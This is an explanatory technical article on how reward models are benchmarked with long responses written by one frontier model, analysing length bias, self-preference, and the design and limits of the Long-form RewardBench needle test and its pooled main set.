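# Testing reward models on long responses written by one frontier model

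## How reward models are tested, and what a single generator changes

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks responses to a prompt. Developers use reward models to train language models and to choose among their outputs, so a fault in a reward model can affect every system that depends on it. Researchers look for such faults by testing reward models on responses whose relative quality they already know. Test responses of a thousand words or more are scarce, unlike short ones, and researchers often have a single frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) write all of them. Using one model removes some sources of error from the test and introduces others.

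### What a reward model does

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people compare outputs of a language model. Second, developers fit a reward model that imitates those comparisons. Third, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The last step uses only the reward model's score, so if scores happen to rise with a confident tone, training pushes the policy towards a confident tone even if nobody wanted it.

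Best-of-N selection does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates N candidate responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models in this role, with 16 candidates per prompt. It also describes rejection sampling, in which developers use the reward model's ranking of the candidates to build a training set.

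Reward models come in two main types. A sequence classifier is a language model with an added output layer that returns one number per response. In the notation of *BiasReducer* (2026), the score is r = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations the model computes from the prompt and response, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). This probability depends only on r₁ − r₂, so only differences between scores are meaningful. For example, adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction.

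A generative judge is a language model that writes out its score or choice, often after written reasoning. The term covers both general chat models prompted to compare two answers and models specially trained for judging, which *RightDiff* (2026) treats as separate groups. A generative judge can score each response by itself or pick the best from a set. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *Long-form RewardBench* and found that judges often gave several responses the same score when they scored each one by itself. A sequence classifier hardly ever produces a tie because its output is continuous.

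### From a test pair to an accuracy

The smallest unit of a test is a prompt with two responses, which the test's makers have labelled better (the chosen response) and worse (the rejected response). The reward model passes if it scores the chosen response higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, and guessing yields 50%. This measure does not reflect how far apart the two scores are. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy with one wrong word, which counts as a full success.

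A best-of-N test sets one chosen response against several rejected ones, and the reward model must rank the chosen one above them all. With four responses, the chance level falls to 25%, which Malik and colleagues wanted because it leaves more room between guessing and a good score. The test is also harder than a single comparison. A reward model that wins any one comparison 80% of the time would win three independent ones about 51% of the time (0.8 cubed). Real comparisons are not independent, since all three share a chosen response, but the difference shows why pairwise and best-of-four scores should not be compared directly. Huang and colleagues also count an item as failed if any rejected response ties with the chosen one, a rule that affects almost only generative judges in scoring mode.

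### Why one model writes the long responses

Long text is expensive to label well. Casper and colleagues point out that developers on a fixed budget have to trade the quality of human feedback against the inclusion of long conversations. They also cite an experiment in which human evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. A 6,000-word report contains far more to verify than a summary does.

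Long responses are also hard to obtain. According to Huang and colleagues, responses in earlier reward-model benchmarks run to tens or hundreds of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and most language models struggle to write more than 1,000 tokens on request. They therefore used Gemini 2.5 to write every response for their needle test, which places errors at known positions in texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Newer models can probably write longer responses, but the cost of human labels remains an obstacle.

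A frontier model supplies such text cheaply and at whatever length the researcher asks for. Using one model for both responses also allows more closely matched pairs. Builders of earlier benchmarks often saved money by having a strong model write the chosen response and a weak one the rejected response. Liu and colleagues object that a reward model can then score well by detecting the strong model's style, even if it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Authorship is a confound in these pairs, meaning that it varies together with the feature under study and its effect can be mistaken for that feature's effect. When one model writes both responses, as GPT-4o does for most of RM-Bench, the researcher can change a fact and leave vocabulary, layout and tone nearly the same. By contrast, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark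 that has 113,836 responses and preferences from a diverse set of people but gives up much of that control.

### An additive model of the score

A small model makes the gain from a single author precise. It is an explanatory device and not a published result, and its terms are deliberately crude:

score = quality + a × length + m + noise

The test is meant to measure quality. The coefficient a is the number of points a particular reward model adds per unit of length, and it is negative if the model subtracts points for length. The term m is the effect of the match between the reward model and the generator, the model that wrote the response. It is positive if the reward model adds points for text from that generator, negative if it subtracts them, and zero if it does neither. Noise covers everything else that affects the score.

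A pairwise test uses only the difference between two scores. With c for the chosen response and r for the rejected one, subtraction gives:

score(c) − score(r) = [quality(c) − quality(r)] + a × [length(c) − length(r)] + [m(c) − m(r)] + [noise(c) − noise(r)]

If one model wrote both responses, m(c) equals m(r), so the third bracket is zero however large m is, even if no one has measured it. If the two responses have the same length, the second bracket is zero for every value of a. When both conditions hold, only the quality gap and noise remain.

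The following table uses invented numbers and leaves out noise. The reward model adds 0.5 points per 1,000 tokens (a) and 0.8 points for text from its own model family (m). The chosen response always has quality 6 and the rejected one quality 5, so a perfect judge would score them 1 point apart.

| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by an outsider, 1,000 tokens; rejected by a relative, 2,000 tokens | 6 + 0.5 + 0 = 6.5 | 5 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 6.8 | −0.3 |
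| Both by the relative; 1,000 and 2,000 tokens | 6 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 7.3 | 5 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 6.8 | +0.5 |
| Both by the relative; 2,000 tokens each | 6 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 7.8 | 5 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 6.8 | +1.0 |
| Both by the outsider; 2,000 tokens each | 6 + 1.0 + 0 = 7.0 | 5 + 1.0 + 0 = 6.0 | +1.0 |

In the first row, the reward model scores the worse response higher. When both responses have the same author, it scores the better one higher, but the difference in length still cancels half of the quality gap. When the lengths also match, the scores reflect the full quality gap, and the result is the same whether or not the author is related to the reward model.

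Two published regressions have a similar structure. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) models a generative judge's rating as the sum of its general leniency, its sensitivity to a human reference score, a bonus for its own outputs and a bonus for outputs from its model family. The human score has the same role as the common author in a matched pair, because without it a judge that really does write better answers would look biased. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) predicts which of two answers a GPT-4-based judge will prefer by adding terms for the models, the difference in length and the instruction. The length term is zero when the lengths are equal, which lets the paper estimate a model's win rate if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

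### Judges, generators and other authors

The cancellation works only if m is a fixed bonus. It fails if the match between judge and generator changes how well the judge registers quality. A judge might spot errors more easily in prose like its own, or it might overlook them because models in its family make the same mistakes. In either case, the quality gap is multiplied by a factor that depends on the combination of judge and generator (a statistical interaction), and subtraction does not remove that factor.

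Suppose the true quality gap between two responses is 1, and the noise in the difference between their scores is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. If reward model A detects the whole gap in the generator's text, it ranks 84% of pairs correctly. If reward model B detects only 0.4 of the gap, it ranks 66% correctly. With responses written by a generator from B's family, the order might reverse, even though neither reward model has changed. Tests that use a single generator are therefore more reliable for comparing one reward model's results across conditions, such as early and late errors, than for ranking different reward models.

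The evidence that bonuses exist is much clearer than the evidence on how large such interactions are. *CHARM* (2025) reports that reward models overvalue responses from certain policies, and a preliminary probe found the same in generative reward models. Both findings are evidence about m. The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues lets sensitivity to quality vary by judge but not by who wrote the text, so it cannot detect the multiplier directly. When they fitted it separately for each aspect of quality, GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves more on logical correctness than on most other aspects. This hints at a multiplier, because a bonus that varies with the kind of quality is not quite constant.

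Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that reward models raise or lower scores according to how closely a response resembles the style of particular language models. Two responses from one author can differ in this resemblance, most obviously when someone has inserted a sentence by another author into one of them, and a little of m then remains after the subtraction.

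If every response comes from one model, the test can't show how a reward model's scores change from one author to another. This matters less for best-of-N selection, where all N candidates for a prompt come from one policy, so any fixed bonus the reward model gives that policy's text cancels out, just as a fixed bonus for the frontier model's text does in the test. However, the reward model's sensitivity to quality still has to carry over from the frontier model's text to the policy's.

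Malik and colleagues have the most direct evidence on that kind of transfer. Their benchmark uses responses from 20 models and some human writing, and its scores correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, they trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. Reward models that were well matched to the policy all did about equally well, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Those built from a different starting model often failed to improve the policy at all, even when they had top benchmark scores. Llama 3.1 Instruct counted as a different starting model, although it and Tulu descend from the same base model. Drawing responses from many sources therefore did not make the benchmark a reliable guide to training results, and there is little reason to expect a benchmark with a single generator to do better.

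### Length bias and length artefacts

Matching the lengths of the two responses in a pair removes the term a × length from their comparison, but it does not make a pair of 1,000-token responses comparable with a pair of 8,000-token responses. In the additive model, accuracy on length-matched pairs does not depend on length, so a bias toward long or short text cannot explain a fall in measured accuracy as the pairs get longer. Noise may instead grow with length; in the invented example above, doubling the standard deviation of the noise lowers reward model A's accuracy from 84% to 69%. One wrong sentence may also lower the score less in a long response. Or the long responses may be unusual text, in which case the problem is in the data.

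That last possibility is why length bias and length artefacts need separate names. Length bias is a reward model's tendency to change its score with length when quality stays the same. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of automatic scores for translations, defines it as the average score at a given length minus the true quality, and finds that scores fall further below true quality as translations get longer. The familiar bias in reward models is toward longer responses, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces to training data where longer responses are overrepresented among the chosen ones.

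Fein and colleagues measured length bias with a single generator. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school mathematics problems repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each (171 and 184 words on average). The same model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often in both versions, but none of the five they tested did. An older model ranked the correct answer higher more often when it was verbose. Several newer ones did so less often, and could score a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. The newer models had been trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected for it.

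A correlation between score and length is weaker evidence of length bias. In the data of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the judges rated longer answers higher, but the link almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores. The human raters also thought the longer answers were better, so the judges may have been responding to quality rather than length.

A length artefact is a feature of the test data, such as padding, repetition or truncation, that comes from how someone made a text long or short. Some experiments introduce one deliberately. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lengthened answers with redundant phrases, and the models under test preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time. Unintended artefacts are more troublesome. When a generator stopped short of its target, Huang and colleagues had it continue where necessary until the token count was right, and text added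 this way may repeat what came before. A reward model that gives a repetitive text a lower score has judged it correctly, but on a chart of score against length this looks the same as bias. Dubois and colleagues guarded against deliberate truncation, in which a developer shortens answers where its model does badly so that the length correction compensates for the poor quality.

Longer text can also be better text. Dubois and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to answer the same instructions concisely or in detail, and a judge based on the same model compared these answers with GPT-4 Turbo's standard ones. Any fixed self-preference cancels because the same model wrote both answers. The win rate was still 22.9% for the concise prompt and 64.3% for the detailed one. Length bias explains part of that gap, but the more detailed answers also have more content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based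 Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports human votes on a similar comparison. People preferred concise GPT-4 answers to the benchmark's reference answers 10.8% of the time, whereas the length-controlled formula gave 35.2%. The formula had apparently removed real differences in content along with the effect of length.

To distinguish a reward model's length bias from an artefact of the data set, a researcher has to test the model on responses by other authors, where the bias should persist and the artefact should disappear. This test requires both long and short responses from each author. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) calls this condition positivity when discussing length-controlled win rates: if a model's answers are nearly all long, no regression can separate the effect of their length from the effect of who wrote them. A single frontier model that writes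 responses of every length on request meets the condition, but only for its own responses.

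## Errors planted in long Gemini responses

The pairs in the Long-form Needle-in-a-Haystack Test come close to the additive model's ideal pair because one generator writes both responses and they are almost equally long. Huang and colleagues published the test in March 2026 alongside their main benchmark, which pools responses from many models. It is named after tests of long-document reading, in which a language model has to find one fact (the needle) that a researcher has hidden in a long text (the haystack). Here the needle is an error that the researchers plant in the rejected response. The reward model only has to score that response lower, not locate the error.

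### Building the pairs

Huang and colleagues drew 100 instructions at random from their benchmark. They left out mathematical reasoning, where an inserted error would have disrupted later steps. Gemini 2.5 (the paper doesn't specify Pro or Flash) then answered each instruction at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers extended answers that were too short, or mention trimming those that were too long.

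The researchers inserted either a false fact or some harmful content into each rejected response, and a similar but true or harmless passage in the same place in the chosen response. GPT-4o wrote the factual passages from the text around the insertion point. For the safety pairs, the researchers used preset harmful phrases based on common problems in an existing safety test. In a made-up example, a sentence added to an essay on bridges might date the opening of the Brooklyn Bridge to 1883 in the chosen version and to 1903 in the rejected one.

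If only the rejected response had an insertion, it would be slightly longer and would contain an abrupt sentence that the chosen one lacked, so a reward model could pass by penalizing any break in the flow. The harmless insertion in the chosen response means that both versions have a break. Any fixed bonus for Gemini's prose, or for GPT-4o's prose in the inserted sentence, also cancels out. Gemini's own mistakes are in both versions too, so they don't affect which one is better.

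Huang and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 for its "demonstrated proficiency in generating responses beyond 2K tokens". The longest target is 8,000 tokens, so this reason does not establish that the longest answers are as well written as the short ones.

### Accuracy by length and position

Huang and colleagues tested two reward models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was the generative judge, and Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was the sequence classifier. They calculated each model's accuracy by response length and error position.

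GPT-4o did relatively well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally worse on longer ones. It also did worse when the error was in the middle of a response than when it was near the beginning or the end. The Skywork model's accuracy changed much less with length, but it depended strongly on position and was highest for errors near the end. The paper's discussion gives no sizes or confidence intervals for these trends.

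Huang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's pattern to the "lost in the middle" effect, an earlier finding that language models make less use of information in the middle of a long input than of information at its ends. Whether this explanation fits depends on how GPT-4o read the pairs, which the paper does not make clear. If GPT-4o scored each response by itself, the middle of the response was roughly the middle of the input, and the explanation fits. If it read both responses together and picked one, the end of the first response and the start of the second were in the middle of the input. The effect would then produce a simple dip in the middle of each response only if GPT-4o processed the two responses as separate texts.

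Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier may learn during training to concentrate on the later part of its input, because the two inputs in a training pair start with the same instruction and differ only in the response. That would explain why a classifier gives more weight to the response than to the instruction. It is less clear why it would give more weight to the last thousand tokens of a response than to the first thousand, because two responses in a training pair usually differ from their opening words. A simpler possibility is that text close to the last token has more influence on the score, because classifiers of this kind usually compute the score from the activations at that token. Huang and colleagues did not run an experiment that could decide between these explanations.

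The effect of length is also hard to separate from the effect of an error's position. In a 1,000-token response, every error is within 500 tokens of one end. In an 8,000-token response, seven-eighths of the possible positions are more than 500 tokens from both ends. If GPT-4o has trouble with errors deep inside a text, its average accuracy will fall with length even if length has no other effect. A researcher could test this with the existing pairs by taking only the errors in the first 500 tokens and comparing accuracy across the eight lengths. If accuracy still falls with length, depth alone can't be the cause.

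### How many errors each pair contains

Huang and colleagues set the number of insertions with a formula, n = length / 1,000, and state that this keeps the density of inserted content the same at every length. Each insertion seems to have its own pair, although the formula reads more naturally as putting eight errors in one 8,000-token rejected response. Over the eight lengths, the formula gives 1 + 2 + ... + 8 = 36 insertions for each instruction. With 100 instructions and two kinds of error, that makes 100 × 36 × 2 = 7,200, exactly the number of pairs in the paper.

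The paper's breakdown of accuracy by error position also supports this, since it only makes sense if a pair has one error in one place. Still, one error per pair is an inference that the paper never states outright, and the accompanying code would be the place to confirm it. Alternatively, each long response might contain several inserted passages, all but one of them true or harmless in both versions. That would also fit the total and would make the wording about density correct.

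| Possible construction | Number of pairs | Errors in an 8,000-token rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| One insertion per pair | 100 × 36 × 2 = 7,200 | 1 |
| Several insertions per pair, only one of them false or harmful | 100 × 36 × 2 = 7,200 | 1 |
| All insertions for one length in the same pair, all false or harmful | 100 × 8 × 2 = 1,600 | 8 |

If each pair has only one error, a planted sentence of 25 tokens makes up 2.5% of a 1,000-token response but only 0.3% of an 8,000-token one. GPT-4o might then be less accurate on long responses because one bad sentence matters less in a long text, which may be appropriate if the judge is rating the response as a whole.

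If all the errors did go into the same pair, the result for GPT-4o would be more striking. Suppose a judge has a 40% chance of spotting each error, needs to spot only one, and guesses if it spots none. Its accuracy with k errors is 1 − 0.6ᵏ/2, which is 70% for one error and 99% for eight. A judge equally skilled at any length should therefore do much better on long responses, so a decline would mean that its chance of spotting each error had fallen sharply. Keeping the number of errors constant and keeping their density constant are different experiments, and neither alone isolates the effect of length.

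Dilution could also explain why the classifier seemed more robust than the judge. Suppose the error lowers both models' underlying assessments by 0.8 points in a 1,000-token response and by 0.1 points in an 8,000-token one. The classifier's continuous score still ranks both pairs correctly. If the judge has to report whole numbers, the two versions round to different scores about 80% of the time at the short length and 10% of the time at the long one. If ties count as failures, as in the main benchmark, the judge's accuracy would drop from 80% to 10%, even though the error lowered its underlying assessment as much as the classifier's at each length.

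This problem disappears if GPT-4o chose between the two responses instead of scoring them, but their order then matters. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) swapped the order of two long outputs and counted how often a judge picked the same position both times, contradicting its first choice. The rate varied substantially between judges and data sets. Huang and colleagues don't report such a swap for the needle test.

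A judge that chooses by position when it can't find a difference would distort both its average accuracy and how its accuracy changes with length. Suppose it spots the error in 60% of short pairs and 20% of long ones, and otherwise picks the response shown first 70% of the time. Its accuracy falls 12 points, from 88% to 76%, if the chosen response always comes first, and 28 points, from 72% to 44%, if the chosen response always comes second. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results would give a fall of 20 points, from 80% to 60%.

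The sample size also limits what a reader can conclude from individual results. If each combination of length and position has 100 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% interval of about ±9 points (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.09). With 36 such combinations, one or two would fall outside their intervals by chance. Combining all positions at one length gives a more precise estimate. At 8,000 tokens there would be 800 pairs for each kind of error, but eight pairs share each base response, so they are not independent. With a correlation of 0.3 between pairs from the same response, the 800 pairs are equivalent to about 260 independent ones, and the interval is about ±6 points instead of the ±3 that 800 independent pairs would give. A broad decline over eight lengths could still be detectable with this much noise, but an unusual result for a single combination is weak evidence.

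### Whether models hit a length target

Dilution and rounding would affect any text, but the needle test also depends on whether Gemini's long answers are comparable with its short ones. That depends partly on how often the researchers had to extend the long ones.

The most relevant measurements come from *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested 26 models on tasks in English and Chinese with a required length between 16 and 8,192 words (characters for Chinese). This length was an exact target, a maximum or a minimum. The Gemini 2.5 model tested was a Pro preview from March 2025.

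When asked for at least 4,096 words, Gemini fell short by an average of 3%, counting answers that met the minimum as zero. At 8,192 words, its average shortfall was 14%, close to the best result, o3-mini's 12%, and far below GPT-4o's 83%. Huang and colleagues therefore had good reason to prefer Gemini to GPT-4o as a generator. Their longest target, 8,000 tokens, is roughly 6,000 English words, which is between the two minimums, so Gemini's average answer probably needed only a little more text to reach it.

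Zhang and colleagues also convert each shortfall into a score of 100 × e^(−5d), where d is the shortfall as a fraction of the target, and answers that meet the minimum get 100. If every Gemini answer had been 14% short at 8,192 words, Gemini's score would have been about 50. It was 65.5, so the shortfalls must have varied. For example, if half of the answers had met the minimum and the rest had been 28% short, the score would have been about 62. In the needle test, then, some of the longest answers may have needed no extension and others a lot.

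The shortest responses may instead be longer than their labels. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini for exactly 1,024 words, its answers missed the target by an average of 57%. Its answers almost never fell short when they asked for at least that many, so most of the misses were probably overshoots. If Huang and colleagues extended short answers but did not trim long ones, the nominal 1,000-token group could contain answers of 1,500 tokens or more. The real range of lengths would then be narrower than the labeled range, and any true effect of length would look smaller.

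Repeating the same request is not an easy way to get a long enough answer. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each instruction five times to a set of mostly older models. When asked for a story of 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote an average of 959 words, with a standard deviation of 326. LongWriter-8B, which was trained for long output, averaged 6,320 words, with a standard deviation equal to 45% of that average. Many of the failures were easy to recognise, such as a model stopping after 10 of 40 sections and adding a polite closing phrase, or jumping from an early section to the last one. A researcher who resampled until an answer was long enough would not have to extend it, but might select the runs in which the model had repeated itself.

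Models do not track their own length very well either. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to add a word count to their answers, the models tended to overestimate the length of long answers that were too short. With a target of 8,192 words, more than 10% of answers on average showed what the paper calls lazy strategies, such as stopping early or declining the task. *LongWeave* (2025), which sets its targets in tokens as Huang and colleagues do, also found larger deviations from the target at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens than at shorter lengths.

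Newer models have much less trouble writing at length. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 5,898 words when it had no length limit, and its shortest answer was 5,087 words. At the usual rate of three English words to four tokens, the average is about 8,000 tokens, which is the longest target in the needle test.

Models still differ in how precisely they control length. *StoryScope* (2026) asked for more than 10,000 stories of "approximately N words", with an average target of 6,242. GPT-5.4's stories averaged 6,651 words, but fewer than 10% of them came within a tenth of their own target. Its average error was 40%, so it must often have written too much for short targets or too little for long ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average error of 17%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about half as much as requested.

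A researcher who repeated the needle test today might have to shorten answers more often than lengthen them. *MA-Bench* set a limit of 3,000 words for most of its runs. GPT-6 Astra stayed below the limit in all 50 answers, while Claude Opus 5 exceeded it in 27 of 30 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 30. The benchmark cut the answers that exceeded it off at the limit before grading, which creates another length artefact because the graded texts have no ending.

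### What extension can do to the text

A model that has to keep writing after it has finished its answer risks repeating itself. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) lists repetitive phrasing, topic drift, internal contradictions and structural collapse among the known faults of very long model output. *POLARIS* (2026) later found that the model introduced in that paper repeated itself more as its output grew longer, and that 58% of the non-empty lines in a typical story were exact copies of earlier lines. He et al. also found repetitive loops in the outputs of LongWriter-8B and another model whose lengths varied most.

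None of these measurements used Gemini 2.5, and the model in *POLARIS* is an extreme case. Two other results suggest that a model can continue a text without making it worse. He et al. developed a method that stops a model from ending its answer early and moves it on to the next planned section. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average output on the 100-section task from 445 words to 15,651, and a language-model judge rated the stories as highly as before (86.7% in both cases). But adding planned sections is different from asking a model to lengthen a finished answer.

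*Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in nearly 2,000 stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged about 5,100 words. Compared with stories written from scratch, the density of contradictions was 39% lower when Gemini continued an existing text and 27% lower when it expanded one. This pattern depends on the model, since GPT-4o had more contradictions when expanding a text than when writing from scratch. The comparison is also loose because the tasks used different prompts, and a continuation can be consistent and still be padding. Still, the results suggest that extending a response in the needle test is less likely to introduce contradictions than repetition or thin content.

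Both responses in a needle test pair would contain the same padding, so it could not make the chosen one worse than the other. It could still make the error easier or harder to notice. If the answer states the correct fact three times, a false version of it will stand out as a contradiction. If the answer is so repetitive that a judge rates both versions 3 out of 10, a tie is more likely. Padding is probably more common near the end of a response, so it might also change the results by position. The Skywork model's advantage on late errors could then be partly due to the text around them rather than their distance from the end.

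Huang and colleagues could check this with the data they already have. They could detect crude padding by counting duplicate lines and repeated phrases at each length, as *POLARIS* does. If they recorded which answers needed extension, a better test would be to compare extended and unextended answers of the same final length. If GPT-4o did equally well on both, extension probably would not explain its decline.

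### GPT-4o as author and judge

GPT-4o wrote the factual insertions and also judged them. The experiments on self-preference address its general tendency to favour its own prose, and the matching here removes any fixed bonus. GPT-4o might still have an advantage over the Skywork model, because it can presumably recognise, at least some of the time, that a statement it wrote as false is false. It could also benefit from its own errors. If GPT-4o was mistaken about a fact, the "correct" insertion might be wrong and the "false" one right, so GPT-4o would get credit for repeating its mistake while a better-informed reward model would lose a point.

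This could distort a comparison of the two models' overall accuracy, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's decline with length, because whether GPT-4o has learned a fact does not depend on how much text surrounds it. The safety pairs provide a partial check, since their harmful phrases came from a preset list. Huang and colleagues describe the same trends for the two kinds of error together, so the decline does not appear to be limited to sentences that GPT-4o wrote. They could settle the matter by having another model write a second set of factual errors and testing GPT-4o and a judge from a different family on both sets.

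The test used only one classifier and one judge, which makes this a weaker part of the evidence. The paper attributes robustness to length to sequence classifiers and sensitivity to length to generative models, but the two models also differ in size, base model, training data and developer. Judges also differ greatly from each other. On the paper's main benchmark, GPT-4o scored 60.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 74.6%. The needle test used a version of GPT-4o that was 19 months old at publication, so it is weak evidence of how current judges handle 8,000 tokens.

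Huang and colleagues also trained several classifiers and generative judges on preference pairs of different lengths. The classifiers' accuracy on the main benchmark barely changed with the length of the training data, while the generative judges tended to improve with longer data. This makes a general difference between the two types more plausible, but it can't confirm the needle result because the experiment varied the length of the training responses, not the responses under test.

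### What a planted sentence leaves out

The errors in the needle test are local. GPT-4o saw the text around an insertion point and wrote a passage to fit there, and nothing later in the response depends on that passage. The labels are unusually trustworthy because the researchers know where the fault is and that the two versions are otherwise the same. But the test leaves out most of the faults that *LongWriter-Zero* lists, such as drift, repetition and missing sections, because these are properties of a whole text and a single inserted passage can't represent them.

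The isolation of planted errors could also affect the position results. In ordinary writing, an early mistake often leads to others. A report that gives the wrong population for a city on its first page may then calculate the wrong hospital capacity and recommend the wrong budget, which gives a reward model several chances to detect a problem. A planted error on the first page doesn't lead to later ones, so the classifier's weakness on early errors may be less serious with natural errors than the needle test suggests. Errors that lead to others are most common in mathematical reasoning, which the researchers excluded.

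The safety pairs have a different limitation, which is that a preset harmful phrase probably has little to do with the text around it, such as an essay about bridges. The harmless counterpart is equally out of place, so the reward model has to respond to the harm and not just to the interruption. But harmful content in real responses usually arises from the request and the surrounding text, so a model that detects an unrelated harmful phrase may still miss dangerous advice that fits its context.

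### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A padded control would best separate the effect of length from the quality of Gemini's long writing. The researcher would add the same neutral text to both versions of a 1,000-token pair until they reached 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The error and the passage around it would stay the same, and Gemini would not have to write anything longer. If GPT-4o's accuracy fell about as much as in the original test, length alone would be enough to explain the decline. If it hardly fell, the more likely cause would be what Gemini writes when it has to fill 8,000 tokens. Planting more errors in the padded versions, in proportion to their length, would then show how much of any remaining decline came from dilution.

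A shuffled control would be more useful for testing the position effects. The researcher would rearrange the paragraphs of a long response in the same way in both versions and keep the planted sentence at, say, the 7,000th token. The text around the error would then be a random part of the response rather than its conclusion or an extension. If the Skywork model still did best on late errors, position itself would be the likely cause. Shuffling damages any text that builds an argument, so it suits lists and reference articles better than essays.

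Using documents that are already long would avoid the need for length targets. In *FLAWS* (2025), a language model inserts errors into scientific papers, and five models try to find them. They must identify the erroneous passage, so correctly guessing which version is better does not count. The model that inserts the errors also decides whether a passage matches the error it planted, so one model again has two roles, but *FLAWS* also measures word overlap, which does not depend on that model's judgement. Reward models could take a similar test, with the original paper as the chosen response and the altered one as the rejected response. The researchers would also need to replace a sentence in the original so that both versions had the same amount of inserted text.

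The most direct way to test whether the findings are specific to Gemini is to use a second generator. It would have to write responses across the full range of lengths for the same 100 instructions, with the same planted facts as far as the text allowed. GPT-5.4 can now write 8,000 tokens without extension, at least for some tasks. If GPT-4o's accuracy declined at the same rate in both sets, the decline would be unlikely to be an artefact of Gemini's long answers. If the rates differed, the first thing to compare would be how repetitive each generator's text is. The second set would also show whether the Skywork model is still the more robust of the two when Gemini is not the author.

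## Long responses pooled from many models

More than 15 models answered the prompts in the main set of Long-form RewardBench. The rejected responses contain these models' own mistakes rather than planted errors, including faults that affect the whole text, such as a missing section or a muddled structure. This makes the set more realistic than the needle test. But the responses in an item can differ in author and length as well as quality, so the author and length terms in the additive model no longer cancel as they do in a matched pair.

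### Prompts, responses and labels

Huang and colleagues took prompts from existing collections for five kinds of task: questions from Quora (QA), questions to answer from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), chat requests, writing tasks and mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every prompt from 1 to 10, and they kept those rated above 7. The models that wrote the responses included open ones from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families and proprietary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. The researchers dropped responses shorter than 200 tokens, a low minimum for long-form text.

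For the first four tasks, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt, with weights that add up to 10, and used them to score the responses. The researchers then picked one response at random as the chosen one and took three lower-scoring responses as the rejected ones. If fewer than three scored lower, they picked a different chosen response. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the chosen response with each rejected one, and the researchers kept the item only if the chosen response clearly won every time. For mathematics, a response with the correct solution counts as chosen and one with an incorrect solution as rejected, so no judge was needed. *LongJudgeBench*, the benchmark in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, uses expert labels rather than model labels, partly because labels from a model risk circularity.

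The chosen response could therefore be a middling answer that beat three poor ones, even if a better one was available. The last step also removes every item on which GPT-4o and Gemini disagreed. Those were probably the hardest to judge, so the remaining items are likely easier than a random sample of comparisons between the same models.

### The leading scores

Huang and colleagues list 22 reward models, none newer than mid-2025. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the top four, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The overall score is an average weighted by the number of items in each subset.

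| Reward model | Type | Overall | QA | RAG | Chat | Writing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | Classifier | 74.9 | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 74.6 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 74.4 | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (RewardBench 2) | Classifier | 74.4 | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
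| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 73.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 60.9 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 |
| Random guessing | | 32 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The reasoning column uses pairs because it was hard to find three wrong solutions for every correct one, while the other columns use best-of-four items. The Skywork model's 78.6% in writing and 78.7% in reasoning are therefore very different results. If the three comparisons in a writing item were independent, a model would have to win each about 92% of the time to get 78.6% of the items right.

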